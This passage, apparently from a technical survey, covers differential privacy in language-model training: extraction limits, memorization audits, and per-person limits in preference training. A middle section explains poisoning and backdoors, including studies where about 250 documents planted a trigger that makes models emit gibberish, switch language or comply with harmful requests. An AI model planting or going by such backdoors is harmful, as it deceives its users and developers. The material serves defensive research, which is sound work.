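Repeating a text loosens the limit further. If a phone number appears k times, its owner cares about the difference between training on all k copies and training on none, and group privacy allows that difference to grow with k. Che and colleagues calculate the exact limit, which is 1 − e^(−kε/2) for even k, with a similar formula for odd k.

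| Copies | Limit at ε = 0.1 | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A limit of 1 does not restrict anything. This does not conflict with the negative correlation that Zhang and colleagues found, because they mostly measured the effect of removing one copy while other copies remained.

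The guarantee against extraction also depends on how easily someone could guess the secret without the model. Che and colleagues show that if the chance of guessing it is κ, access to the model can raise that chance to at most e^ε κ + δ. With one guess at seven random digits, κ is 1 in 10 million. Ignoring δ, the limit at ε = 2 is about 7 in 10 million for a single copy, 0.2% for five copies and 89% for eight. For something an outsider could guess one time in ten, such as the genre a novelist writes in, the limit is 74% with a single copy, and a proverb that everyone knows gets no protection, though it doesn't need any.

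### VaultGemma's memorization test

*VaultGemma* tested for memorization with about 1 million samples from across the model's training data. The team gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and compared its continuation with the next 50. A sample counted as exactly memorized if every token matched, and as approximately memorized if the continuation was within an edit distance of 10%. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of its training text, with lower rates in newer generations. The team detected no memorization of either kind in VaultGemma, although the model used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

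The team found no matches in a million attempts, so the true rate for texts sampled this way is probably below about 3 in a million. The guarantee would allow a much higher rate, especially for documents that entered the data several times. But the team tried only one kind of prompt, and VaultGemma predicts text less well than the newer Gemma models, which in itself makes exact reproduction less likely.

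Much less noise may be enough to prevent most extraction. In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of the Gemma 2 design on educational web text with different amounts of noise. Small noise multipliers greatly reduced the share of texts they could extract and hardly affected the models' loss. Some matches remained even at multipliers of 0.01 and above (VaultGemma's was 0.614), but most looked like generalization. For example, a model given "12345" continued with "6789". An extraction test counts this as memorization, although the model could have learned the pattern from many other texts.

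### Clipping and noise tested separately

The audit by Noor and colleagues, partly reported in the previous section, gives the clearest evidence of what each half of DP-SGD contributes. The researchers mixed 800 different secrets into 75,000 ordinary examples and trained each model three times with each method. The table gives the full results, as the percentage of secrets they could extract by taking the model's most likely continuation. The noise in the last row gives ε = 5.

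| Model | Training | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | ordinary | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| | clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ordinary | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| | clipping | 0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| | clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 83.3 |
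| VaultGemma-1B | ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |
| | clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 45.0 |
| All four | clipping and noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Llama and Gemma-2, clipping had roughly the same effect as training on fewer copies. Gemma-2 leaked about as much after ten copies with clipping as after five without it. This fits how clipping works, since it limits how far each copy can move the model but doesn't stop fifty copies from moving it in the same direction.

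The increase for Gemma-3 at 50 copies does not depend on the extraction method. When the researchers sampled ten continuations for each secret instead of taking the most likely one, clipping still raised the rate, from 53% to 82%. Clipping may have made training more effective in general, since Gemma-3's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another also rose, from 75% to 78%. It may also have shortened the gradients of ordinary examples, giving the repeated secrets a larger share of each update. The experiment does not test either explanation.

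Each column of the table covers a different group of secrets, so some groups might have been easier to extract for reasons other than repetition. To check this, the researchers trained Gemma-2 on the same 50 secrets with different numbers of copies. Extraction rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty, so repetition itself increases extraction.

The differences between models are less reliable because they depend heavily on the training settings. In separate runs with settings chosen for each model's accuracy, ordinary training made 96% of the secrets extractable from VaultGemma after ten copies, compared with none in the table. VaultGemma's private pretraining evidently does little to protect data added later by ordinary fine-tuning.

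In those separate runs, noise prevented extraction from Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 without stopping useful learning. With settings chosen for accuracy and ε = 5, Gemma-2 scored 79% on the test of whether one sentence follows from another (87% without privacy), and Gemma-3 scored 72% (81% without). Chance is 33%. The researchers extracted nothing from either model at 1, 10 or 50 copies, and the same was true at ε = 3 and ε = 8. VaultGemma scored only 32% on this test in the table's runs with noise, so it may have leaked nothing because it had learned too little.

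*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (Du, Liu and Cao, 2025) reports similar results from an earlier experiment. GPT-2 models were fine-tuned on data in which copies of a sentence with a secret code made up 0.25% of the samples. After ordinary fine-tuning of all its parameters, a model could output the whole sentence. Private training greatly reduced this risk and the success of membership inference, even with a fairly large ε. Lowering ε further did little more against membership inference. Both experiments tested particular attacks, so stronger ones might still recover some information.

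### The same ε, different memorization

Two models trained with the same ε can memorize very different amounts. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 models on profiles of invented authors, using 60 combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of steps. They adjusted the noise for each combination to give the same ε. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best run's improvement on the task, then asked each model what genre the invented authors wrote in. At ε = 8, on a dataset that paraphrasing had expanded to four times its size, some versions of the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly for more than 80% of the invented authors, while others had memorized very little.

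This is consistent with the guarantee. A genre is easy to guess, and the paraphrases repeat each fact several times, so ε = 8 sets almost no limit on what the model can reveal. The amount it reveals then depends on the training settings. Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates all increased memorization, and settings that improved task performance often also increased it. The spread between models grew with ε, model size and dataset size.

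A regulator therefore cannot test one model at ε = 8, find that it leaks little, and conclude that every model with ε ≤ 8 is safe. Another model with a smaller ε might leak more.

### Removing exposed examples exposes others

Deleting the examples that a model memorizes most can make some of the remaining examples easier to detect. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) measured how easily membership inference could detect each image in a standard set of 50,000 small images, using 200,000 trained models. With the attack set to wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 images that were absent from the training data, it detected 1.5% of those that were present. Leaving the 5,000 most exposed images out of the calculation lowered this rate to 0.1%. But when the researchers deleted those images and trained new models, the attack detected 0.6% of the remaining images.

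Images that had looked safe became exposed after more extreme outliers were deleted. Deleting 5,000 random images did not have this effect, and neither duplicates nor measurement noise explained it. The effect was mostly local. For ten newly exposed images, deleting 25 related images for each produced more than half of the increase in exposure.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found the same in language models (*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on text that contained many email addresses, each appearing once, and extracted some of them with 25,000 prompts. Deleting those addresses and fine-tuning again made others extractable, and the prompts stopped revealing more only after four rounds. The original model had already predicted the newly exposed addresses unusually well.

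Adding training data can also make addresses already in the data easier to extract. When Borkar and colleagues increased the number of addresses tenfold, they could extract up to about 7.5 times as many of the original ones. Some addresses became extractable only later in training, after the model had processed other text containing similar names. When the researchers removed that text and repeated the training step, 167 of 177 such addresses could not be extracted.

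How exposed one person is depends on everyone else's data, so an audit can become outdated when someone else has their data deleted. A differential privacy guarantee avoids this problem because it holds for every possible dataset, including the one left after a deletion.

### Protecting listed secrets

A uniform cap limits the influence of every example, even those that contain nothing private. Ganesh and colleagues propose protecting specific secrets instead. Their example is a company that trains a coding assistant on its own software but doesn't want every employee to be able to extract its trading algorithms.

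The company lists its secrets and records which examples contain each one. For each secret it sets two probabilities, p and r. Anyone whose chance of guessing the secret was at most p before seeing the model must have a chance of at most r afterwards. The company can give sensitive secrets a lower r than minor ones. Unlike ordinary DP, this definition does not hide whether a secret exists or which examples contain it. It can also leave the rest of those examples unprotected.

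The training method first limits how often each secret appears. It gives every example a weight between 0 and 1, choosing the weights to maximize their total while capping the combined weight of the examples that contain any one secret. An example's weight determines how often it is sampled during training. The method then clips gradients and adds enough noise to meet the target for every secret.

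Ganesh and colleagues tested this on abstracts of scientific papers, treating 100,000 rare words as secrets, most of which appeared in 50 to 100 abstracts. Limiting how often each secret was repeated reduced the noise needed by a factor of about eight and the test loss by about 7.5%, compared with training on all the abstracts to meet the same targets. The benefit of dropping examples that repeated a secret was much larger than the small harm from training on less data.

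Other methods apply the same idea within a text. *Selective differential privacy* guarantees protection only for the sensitive parts, while *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025) concentrates the noise on the gradients of sensitive tokens. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) notes that the selective method requires knowing which items are private. Ganesh and colleagues call identifying the secrets perhaps the hardest part of using their definition. For software, records of who wrote each file and which other files use it may help, but ordinary web text has no such records. A uniform cap needs no list of secrets, so it protects even those that nobody thought to include, but it also restricts what the model can learn from rare texts that contain nothing private.

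## Poisoning by a few examples and by many

*Poisoning* means placing examples in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. A *backdoor* is a behaviour implanted this way that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare word, so ordinary tests tend to miss it. Poisoning depends on a small part of the data having a large effect on the model, which a cap on per-example influence is supposed to prevent. In practice, the cap works well against a few poisoned examples but fails against many.

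### What a private learner guarantees

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derive a limit on what a poisoner can achieve. Their attacker knows the whole training set and the training algorithm, but not the random numbers the algorithm will draw. The attacker may change, add or delete up to k items. A cost C measures how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal. For example, C could be the model's loss on inputs for which the attacker wants particular answers. Because training is random, the attacker can only try to minimize the expected cost, J.

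Suppose that training is ε-private with δ = 0, that C is never negative, and that D′ differs from the clean dataset D in one item. The expected value of a non-negative quantity is the integral of the probability that it exceeds each level a:

J(D) = ∫ Pr[C > a given D] da, for a from 0 to infinity.

"The trained model has a cost above a" is one possible outcome of training, so the definition of differential privacy applies to it:

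Pr[C > a given D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[C > a given D′].

Integrating both sides gives J(D) ≤ e^ε J(D′). One poisoned item therefore leaves the attacker with a cost of at least e^(−ε) times the clean value. Repeating the argument for each of k items gives

J(D_k) ≥ e^(−kε) J(D),

where D_k is the dataset with k items changed. To divide the cost by τ, the attacker must therefore change at least (1/ε) ln τ items.

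For ε = 1 and τ = 100, the attacker needs at least five items, because ln 100 is about 4.6. At ε = 0.1 the minimum is 47, and at ε = 8 it is one. These are only minimums, so the theorem doesn't show that five items are enough to cut the cost a hundredfold at ε = 1.

The theorem also limits backdoors. If the cost is minus the backdoor's success rate, k poisoned items can multiply that rate by at most e^(kε). Suppose a cleanly trained model happens to behave as the attacker wants on 0.1% of inputs with the trigger. At ε = 1, two poisoned items can raise this to at most 0.7%, four to 5.5% and six to 40%. With seven, the bound exceeds 100%, so the theorem no longer limits the success rate.

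The result is weaker for DP-SGD because its δ is positive. The lower limit on the expected cost then reaches zero after a finite number of poisoned items, whereas with δ = 0 no number of them can bring a positive expected cost down to exactly zero. For a cost that is at most 1 and starts at 1, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit reaches zero at 13 items.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two simpler kinds of private learner, one that adds noise to the function that training minimizes and one that adds noise to the finished parameters. The attacks succeeded when they poisoned enough items, but they achieved less than the theorem allows. Private training may therefore protect better than the theorem guarantees, although better attacks might come closer to the theorem's limit.

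### How many documents a backdoor needs

Earlier research on poisoning in pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could get into the training data. If an attack's success depends on this percentage, larger models are safer because they train on more data.

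Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their percentage of the training data. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. This gave 24 combinations, each trained with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

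The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. The team measured success by the rise in *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make each token as hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but no attack succeeded with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

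Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the dilution. Another likely reason is that clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no evidence against what it learned from the poisoned documents.

Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. The team resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples again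 mattered more than their share.

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, which the team chose because it is easy to measure during pretraining. A subtler behaviour might need more documents or fewer.

### The guarantee against 250 documents

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Under this guarantee, 250 poisoned documents that each filled one sequence could multiply the probability of any outcome by up to e^(2 × 250) = e^500, or about 10²¹⁷. This limit is meaningless because no probability can exceed 1. The guarantee already becomes meaningless at 13 sequences.

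The limit is even looser for documents longer than one sequence. The poisoned documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so a typical one would span two or three of VaultGemma's sequences. All 250 would then span at least 500 sequences, raising the factor to at least e^1000. Keeping the factor for 250 units to 10 would require an ε of about 0.009 per unit, more than 200 times smaller than VaultGemma's.

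Group privacy (the rule that turns ε into kε) is a crude way to analyse 250 sequences, so the problem could lie in the method rather than the model. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) analyses the whole group directly. When the ratio of noise to sampling probability is large, it approximates the influence of a group of k examples as μ = kq/σ per step, where μ is the measure from the hypothesis test described earlier, q is the sampling probability and σ is the noise multiplier.

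For VaultGemma, q is about 1 in 25,000 and σ is 0.614, so one sequence has μ ≈ 0.000065 per step. Over 100,000 steps, μ grows by a factor of √100,000, or about 316, to about 0.02. For 250 sequences, μ is about 5, which would allow the probability of an outcome to rise from 0.1% to about 98%. The approximation understates μ when σ is as low as VaultGemma's, so the real limit is even looser. The tighter analysis gives a more sensible number, but it still guarantees no useful protection against 250 documents.

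This calculation concerns only the guarantee and does not test VaultGemma itself. A model trained the same way might resist 250 poisoned documents in practice, but the proof is no reason to expect that.

### A few outliers and a coherent group

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested whether DP-SGD, a privacy defence, also stops poisoning from planting a backdoor in a language model. Amulet is a software library for checking how a defence against one risk affects others. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to judge whether sentences were positive or negative, using *LoRA*, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices.

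The researchers poisoned between 6 and 3,367 of the 67,349 training sentences by inserting a trigger word and changing the label to the one the attacker wanted. They measured how often the model gave that label to test sentences containing the trigger. For comparison, they tested an input filter called ONION, which uses a second language model to find and delete words that look out of place, both in the training data and in the sentences that people later submit. They ran each configuration five times.

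The table gives the backdoor's success rate, with accuracy on clean sentences in parentheses, both as percentages. A model trained on clean data without any defence was 95.8% accurate.

| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 | Input filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4 (95.9) | 2.4 (94.4) | 1.3 (90.3) | 7.9 (93.5) |
| 67 | 98.9 (95.9) | 3.6 (94.2) | 2.0 (90.1) | 8.0 (94.2) |
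| 673 | 99.95 (96.2) | 54.7 (94.1) | 50.2 (89.5) | 8.1 (93.8) |
| 3,367 | 100 (95.9) | 97.3 (93.8) | 98.6 (88.1) | 8.3 (93.2) |

DP-SGD almost eliminated a backdoor made with 67 records, halved the success of one made with 673, and had almost no effect on one made with 3,367. Testing only the smallest or only the largest number would have given a misleading picture of how well DP-SGD defends against backdoors.

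In Waheed and colleagues' explanation, the 67 poisoned records are a few outliers, which clipping and noise suppress. The 3,367 records form a small population whose gradients point in a shared direction, so limiting each record's influence does not limit their combined effect.

An invented example shows how clipping could produce this pattern. Suppose a poisoned record's gradient is ten times as long as an ordinary one, and clipping makes all gradients equally long. Without clipping, 67 poisoned records, or 0.1% of the data, supply about 1% of the total gradient length. Clipping reduces their share to 0.1%. But 3,367 poisoned records are 5% of the data, so they still supply 5% after clipping, five times as much as the 67 records supplied without it. Clipping removes only the extra weight that records get from being unusual, so a large group of them can still have a large influence. Clipping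 affects a small group of legitimate examples in the same way, including examples of a rule that rarely comes up.

DP-SGD raised the number of records an attacker needed to succeed half the time from somewhere between 6 and 67 to about 673, or 10 to 110 times as many. If private pretraining had a similar effect on the 250-document attack, the attacker would need roughly 2,500 to 28,000 documents. That would be a real obstacle for some attackers, although it is still a tiny fraction of a pretraining dataset. Neither experiment tests this, and fine-tuning a sentiment classifier is very different from pretraining.

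The theorem explains the direction of the results but not their size. At ε = 1 and 67 records, the guarantee allows an outcome's probability to change by a factor of e^67, or about 10²⁹, so it does not account for the drop from 98.9% to 2.0%. At ε = 8, even a single record could multiply an outcome's probability by almost 3,000. The researchers therefore measured protection against only one attack, and an attacker who designed the poisoned records with DP-SGD in mind might do better.

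The weaker guarantee, ε = 8, gave the better trade-off between backdoor protection and accuracy. With 67 poisoned records, moving from ε = 8 to ε = 1 reduced the backdoor's success by only 1.6 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about four points. Compared with undefended training on clean data, private training lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and at most 7.6 at ε = 1.

The input filter lowered accuracy by roughly two points. It held the attack's success rate near 8% however many records were poisoned, because it removed the trigger from every test sentence that contained one. The remaining 8% is probably the model's ordinary error rate. With 67 poisoned records, DP-SGD at ε = 8 limited the attack more than the filter did, at the same accuracy, but with 673 or more the filter was far more effective.

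The filter relies on the trigger looking out of place, so it should work less well against a trigger that reads naturally, and it cannot help against poisoning that needs no trigger. DP-SGD's protection depends on how many poisoned examples there are, not on what they look like.

### Is it the noise or the clipping?

Studies disagree about whether differential privacy itself protects a model from poisoning, and Waheed and colleagues cite two that suggest it does not. Hong and colleagues, in a 2020 paper on *gradient shaping*, attribute the benefit of DP-SGD to clipping alone. The settings that worked best in their tests had so little noise that the privacy guarantee was too weak to certify anything. According to Razmi, Lou and Xiong in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, Hong and colleagues had observed that the gradients of poisoned examples are longer than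 those of clean ones and point in different directions, so they used DP-SGD to even out the difference. It gave some protection against certain poisoning attacks but did not do well against backdoors.

The Amulet results fit the view that clipping matters more than noise, since adding enough noise to lower ε from 8 to 1 achieved little more. But the researchers did not test clipping without noise, so they cannot separate the two effects. The experiments described earlier, on memorized secrets and planted images, did test clipping alone, and it failed against frequent repetition and an example designed to survive it. Clipping may be enough against attackers who don't expect it, but a guarantee against attackers who do requires noise.

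In the other contrary study, a 2021 workshop paper, Jagielski and Oprea argue that differential privacy is not in itself a defence against poisoning. Waheed and colleagues summarize the paper as showing that a private model can be more susceptible to poisoning than an undefended one when both are compared with an ordinary model trained on clean data. The reason is that private training and poisoning both reduce accuracy on the same records.

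Whether private training seems to help against poisoning depends on the baseline. Suppose poisoning lowers an ordinary model's accuracy on clean inputs from 95% to 90%, and a private model's from 88% to 86%. Private training seems to help, because the private model loses two points instead of five. But the ordinary model is still the better choice for someone who wants the most accurate model after an attack. This objection applies mainly to attacks that aim to lower accuracy in general. A backdoor leaves accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged, so the Amulet experiment could measure the backdoor's success and the loss of accuracy separately.

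Razmi and colleagues tried to resolve the disagreement with two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects. They added a small patch to half the images in one class and relabelled them as another class. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded on 98.1% of the patched object images and 100% of the patched digits. Lower privacy budgets usually reduced its success, so noise does contribute, but they also reduced accuracy. Other settings had a large effect too, which may be why earlier studies reached different conclusions.

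They also tested methods that protect only each example's label. A backdoor has to link the trigger to the attacker's label, so hiding the influence of individual labels can weaken that link. This takes less noise than protecting the whole example. With fewer poisoned images, one such method removed the effect of the attack and kept the highest accuracy of the methods they compared. Preference training has the same weakness, where an attacker may be able to corrupt only the labels.

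Another method, *PATE*, divides the data among many "teacher" models, which then vote on the labels used to train a "student" model. Razmi and colleagues find that PATE resists backdoors largely because of this division. Each record reaches only one teacher, so k poisoned records can change at most k votes. If 100 teachers vote 80 to 20 for an answer, an attacker has to change at least 30 votes even to force a tie. This limit holds no matter how unusual or coherent the poisoned records are, and it doesn't depend on noise.

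### Certifying one trained model

A certificate can be stronger than a differential privacy guarantee if it covers only a particular dataset and prediction. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* derives such certificates from DP-SGD. The method trains many models on the same data with different random choices, takes a majority vote, and calculates how far poisoning could change the vote.

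Suppose there are two possible answers and 95% of the models predict the first. If the poisoned group has μ = 1, at least 74% would still predict it, so the prediction is safe. If μ = 2, that minimum falls to 36%, and an attacker might be able to reverse the vote. The method can also allow for small changes to the test input, which matters for backdoors because the attacker controls the trigger as well as the training data. The experiments cover only two standard sets of small images, and applying the method to a large language model would take a great deal of compute because it requires training many models.

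*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) certifies a single model without adding noise to its training. The method tracks all the parameter values that training could have reached if someone had changed up to n examples. In its fastest form, it stores a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, and the two are equal at the start of training.

1. For each example in the batch, it calculates limits on the gradient that hold for every parameter value currently within range.
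2. It works out the smallest and largest average gradient that could result from changing n examples in the batch.
3. It uses these two averages to update the lower and upper limits of each parameter.

Different versions of the second step cover different kinds of change. Suppose a batch has five examples, whose gradients for one parameter are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 1. Someone who can remove one example can lower the average as far as 0.5 (by removing the 3) or raise it as far as 1.5 (by removing the −1).

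If someone can replace an example with anything, the new example's gradient could be arbitrarily large, so the average has no limit. To limit it, the method clips each entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. With κ = 4, the average can be as low as −0.4, when a −4 replaces the 3, and as high as 2, when a 4 replaces the −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, a parameter that starts at 1 would end the step between 0.8 and 1.04. The method has to account for every value in that range at the next step, so the range tends to widen as training continues.

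The finished ranges serve three purposes.

- **Poisoning.** If every set of parameters within the ranges gives the same answer to a question, no permitted attack could have changed that answer.
- **Unlearning.** People sometimes ask a company to delete their data, which may require it to retrain its model. If the method certifies that an answer would stay the same after the removal of any n examples, the company can keep using the current model for that question until it has received n requests.
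- **Privacy.** A company can protect its training data by adding noise to a model's answers instead of its parameters. An answer that would survive many replacements reveals little about any one example, so it needs less noise.

The reduction in noise can be large. For a yes-or-no answer, the standard method must assume that one example could change the answer completely. Sosnin and colleagues show that if an answer is stable under n replacements, the relevant measure of sensitivity falls from 1 to at most e^(−nε/6), which is about 0.007 at ε = 2 and n = 15. In three tests, their method kept nearly all of a model's accuracy at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method required. Their method protects only the answers, so the company could not publish the model's parameters under the same guarantee.

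Abstract Gradient Training is consistent with the earlier case in which one clipped example moved a model from one minimum of the loss to another. In that case, the parameter's range would grow to include both minima, and the method would not certify any answer that differs between them. The certificates also assume that the starting parameters, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate stay fixed.

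The main obstacle is scale. The most precise version of the method solves a large optimization problem that covers the whole training run. For a model with 10 parameters and 128 training examples, this took almost an hour and gave ranges with a total width of 15, while the fast version took about two seconds and gave a total width of 340. The fast version usually adds less computation than another training run would, but its ranges grow looser for wider and deeper networks and for tasks with many possible answers.

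Sosnin and colleagues have certified small networks that predict electricity use, recognize handwritten digits or classify eye scans, as well as the final layers of a network that steers a car. In the test closest to language modelling, they left GPT-2 unchanged and trained a network with 100 hidden units to classify film reviews from GPT-2's numerical summaries.

At this scale, the method can give useful guarantees against fairly large groups. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned the last layer of a network on batches of 6,000 eye scans, half of which showed a new disease. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 labels in each batch could be wrong. Large batches help because each poisoned example has a smaller share of each step, and short training runs help because the ranges have less time to widen.

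For handwritten digits, Sosnin and colleagues compared their certificates with those from *deep partition aggregation*, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, much as PATE does. It used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds for Abstract Gradient Training, but it gave stronger guarantees in every case they tested.

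## Limiting one person's say in preference training

Preference training uses *comparisons*, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer a rater preferred. One rater may supply hundreds of comparisons, so limiting each comparison's influence may hardly limit the rater's total influence.

### The loss on one comparison

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. The usual assumption about raters, the Bradley-Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores Δ more than the other, the probability that a rater prefers it is

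σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

The *logistic loss* is −ln σ(Δ), which is small when the scores agree with the label. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers while staying close to a reference model, usually a copy of the model saved before preference training.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the same loss but sets the score of answer y to prompt x at β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Here π and π_ref are the probabilities of the answer under the trained model and the reference model, and a larger β keeps the two closer together. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, write the gradient of this loss as

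−β ψ v, where ψ = σ(−Δ) and v = ∇ ln π(preferred answer) − ∇ ln π(rejected answer).

The weight ψ shows how strongly the label contradicts the current scores.

| Lead of the preferred answer, Δ | Loss | Weight ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −4 | 4.02 | 0.98 |
| −40 | 40.00 | 1.00 |

The loss can grow without limit, but the weight ψ never exceeds 1, so even the most surprising label gets at most twice the weight of a label on two answers with equal scores. Reversing a label changes its weight from ψ to ψ − 1, which shifts the gradient by βv regardless of the scores.

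The vector v has no such cap. It sums a contribution from every token of both answers, so it can be very large when the answers are long or strange. Per-example clipping would limit its size, but neither clipping nor the logistic loss limits how many comparisons one person supplies.

### Protecting a label, a comparison or a person

*Label privacy* hides which answer the rater preferred and treats the prompt and both answers as public. *Example privacy* hides the whole comparison. *Person-level privacy* hides everything one rater supplied, or only that rater's labels if the texts are public.

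Label privacy suits a well-known summarization dataset in which the prompts are public Reddit posts and a model wrote the summaries. It would not be enough for a chatbot user's question about an illness, because the prompt itself is private.

The standard way to protect a label is *randomized response*, which keeps the label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) (73% at ε = 1) and otherwise reverses it. Ordinary training on these labels would underestimate how strongly raters prefer one answer. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) corrects for this by rescaling the labels. Its loss replaces 1 and 0 with e^ε/(e^ε − 1) and −1/(e^ε − 1), which are 1.58 and −0.58 at ε = 1. A true label of 1 then averages 0.73 × 1.58 − 0.27 × 0.58, which is about 1, as it should be.

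Jiang and colleagues' PrivDPO randomizes the weight ψ instead of the label. The weight becomes ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1) with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1) otherwise. Putting the rescaled labels into the logistic loss produces the same weights with the same probabilities, so the two methods are equivalent for a single pass through the data. PrivDPO only multiplies each comparison's loss by a random number, so it doesn't have to handle a separate gradient for each comparison. In tests on Llama, Pythia and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, it consistently outperformed the other private methods.

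Label privacy does not cap the influence of the whole comparison. At ε = 1 the randomized weight can reach 1.58 in either direction, and at ε = 0.1 it can reach 10.5. The method hides the label by enlarging each comparison's push and randomizing its direction, but it does not clip v. It therefore does nothing more to stop an attacker who can insert unusual prompts and answers.

### A rater with 1,000 comparisons

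Suppose a rater always prefers the answer that favours one political party, and randomized response protects each of the rater's 1,000 labels at ε = 1. Any one randomized label reveals little, but about 731 of them will favour the party, give or take 14, compared with about 269 for a rater who always prefers the opposite. An observer who sees all the labels can therefore tell the two raters apart with near certainty. By group privacy, the guarantee for all of a rater's labels together is ε = 1,000, which allows the probability of an output to differ between the two raters by a factor of up to about 10⁴³⁴.

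A guarantee of ε = 1 for the whole person would require ε = 0.001 for each label. Randomized response would then leave only 50.025% of the labels unchanged, making them almost random. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for n people who each supply m comparisons. Its error bound for randomized response is proportional to √(m/n)/ε, so the bound gets worse as each person supplies more comparisons, even though more data should help.

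One remedy is to keep at most k examples from each person. This is easy when every example belongs to one person, but Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's My Data Too* that an email may contain secrets of its sender and of every recipient. A comparison can also involve two people, the user who wrote the prompt and the rater who judged the answers. Finding the largest set of examples that keeps everyone within the limit is then NP-hard, which means no known efficient method solves it in every case. A simple greedy selection did about as well as more elaborate methods in most of their tests, though it favours examples that involve fewer people.

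Another remedy is to average each person's gradients and clip the average, so that 1,000 comparisons from one person count as one contribution. Zhang and colleagues' AUP-RLHF method refines this idea when training a reward model.

1. It draws a random batch of people and averages each person's gradients.
2. It checks whether most of these averages lie within a distance τ of one another, and stops training if they do not.
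3. It drops anyone whose average lies within 2τ of fewer than half the batch, and keeps anyone within 2τ of at least two thirds. It keeps people between these limits with some probability.
4. It averages the remaining gradients and adds noise in proportion to τ.

Averages over m comparisons vary less from person to person as m grows, so the clipping length τ can shrink in proportion to 1/√m. The noise can then be smaller than with a fixed clipping length.

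### Scores after private preference training

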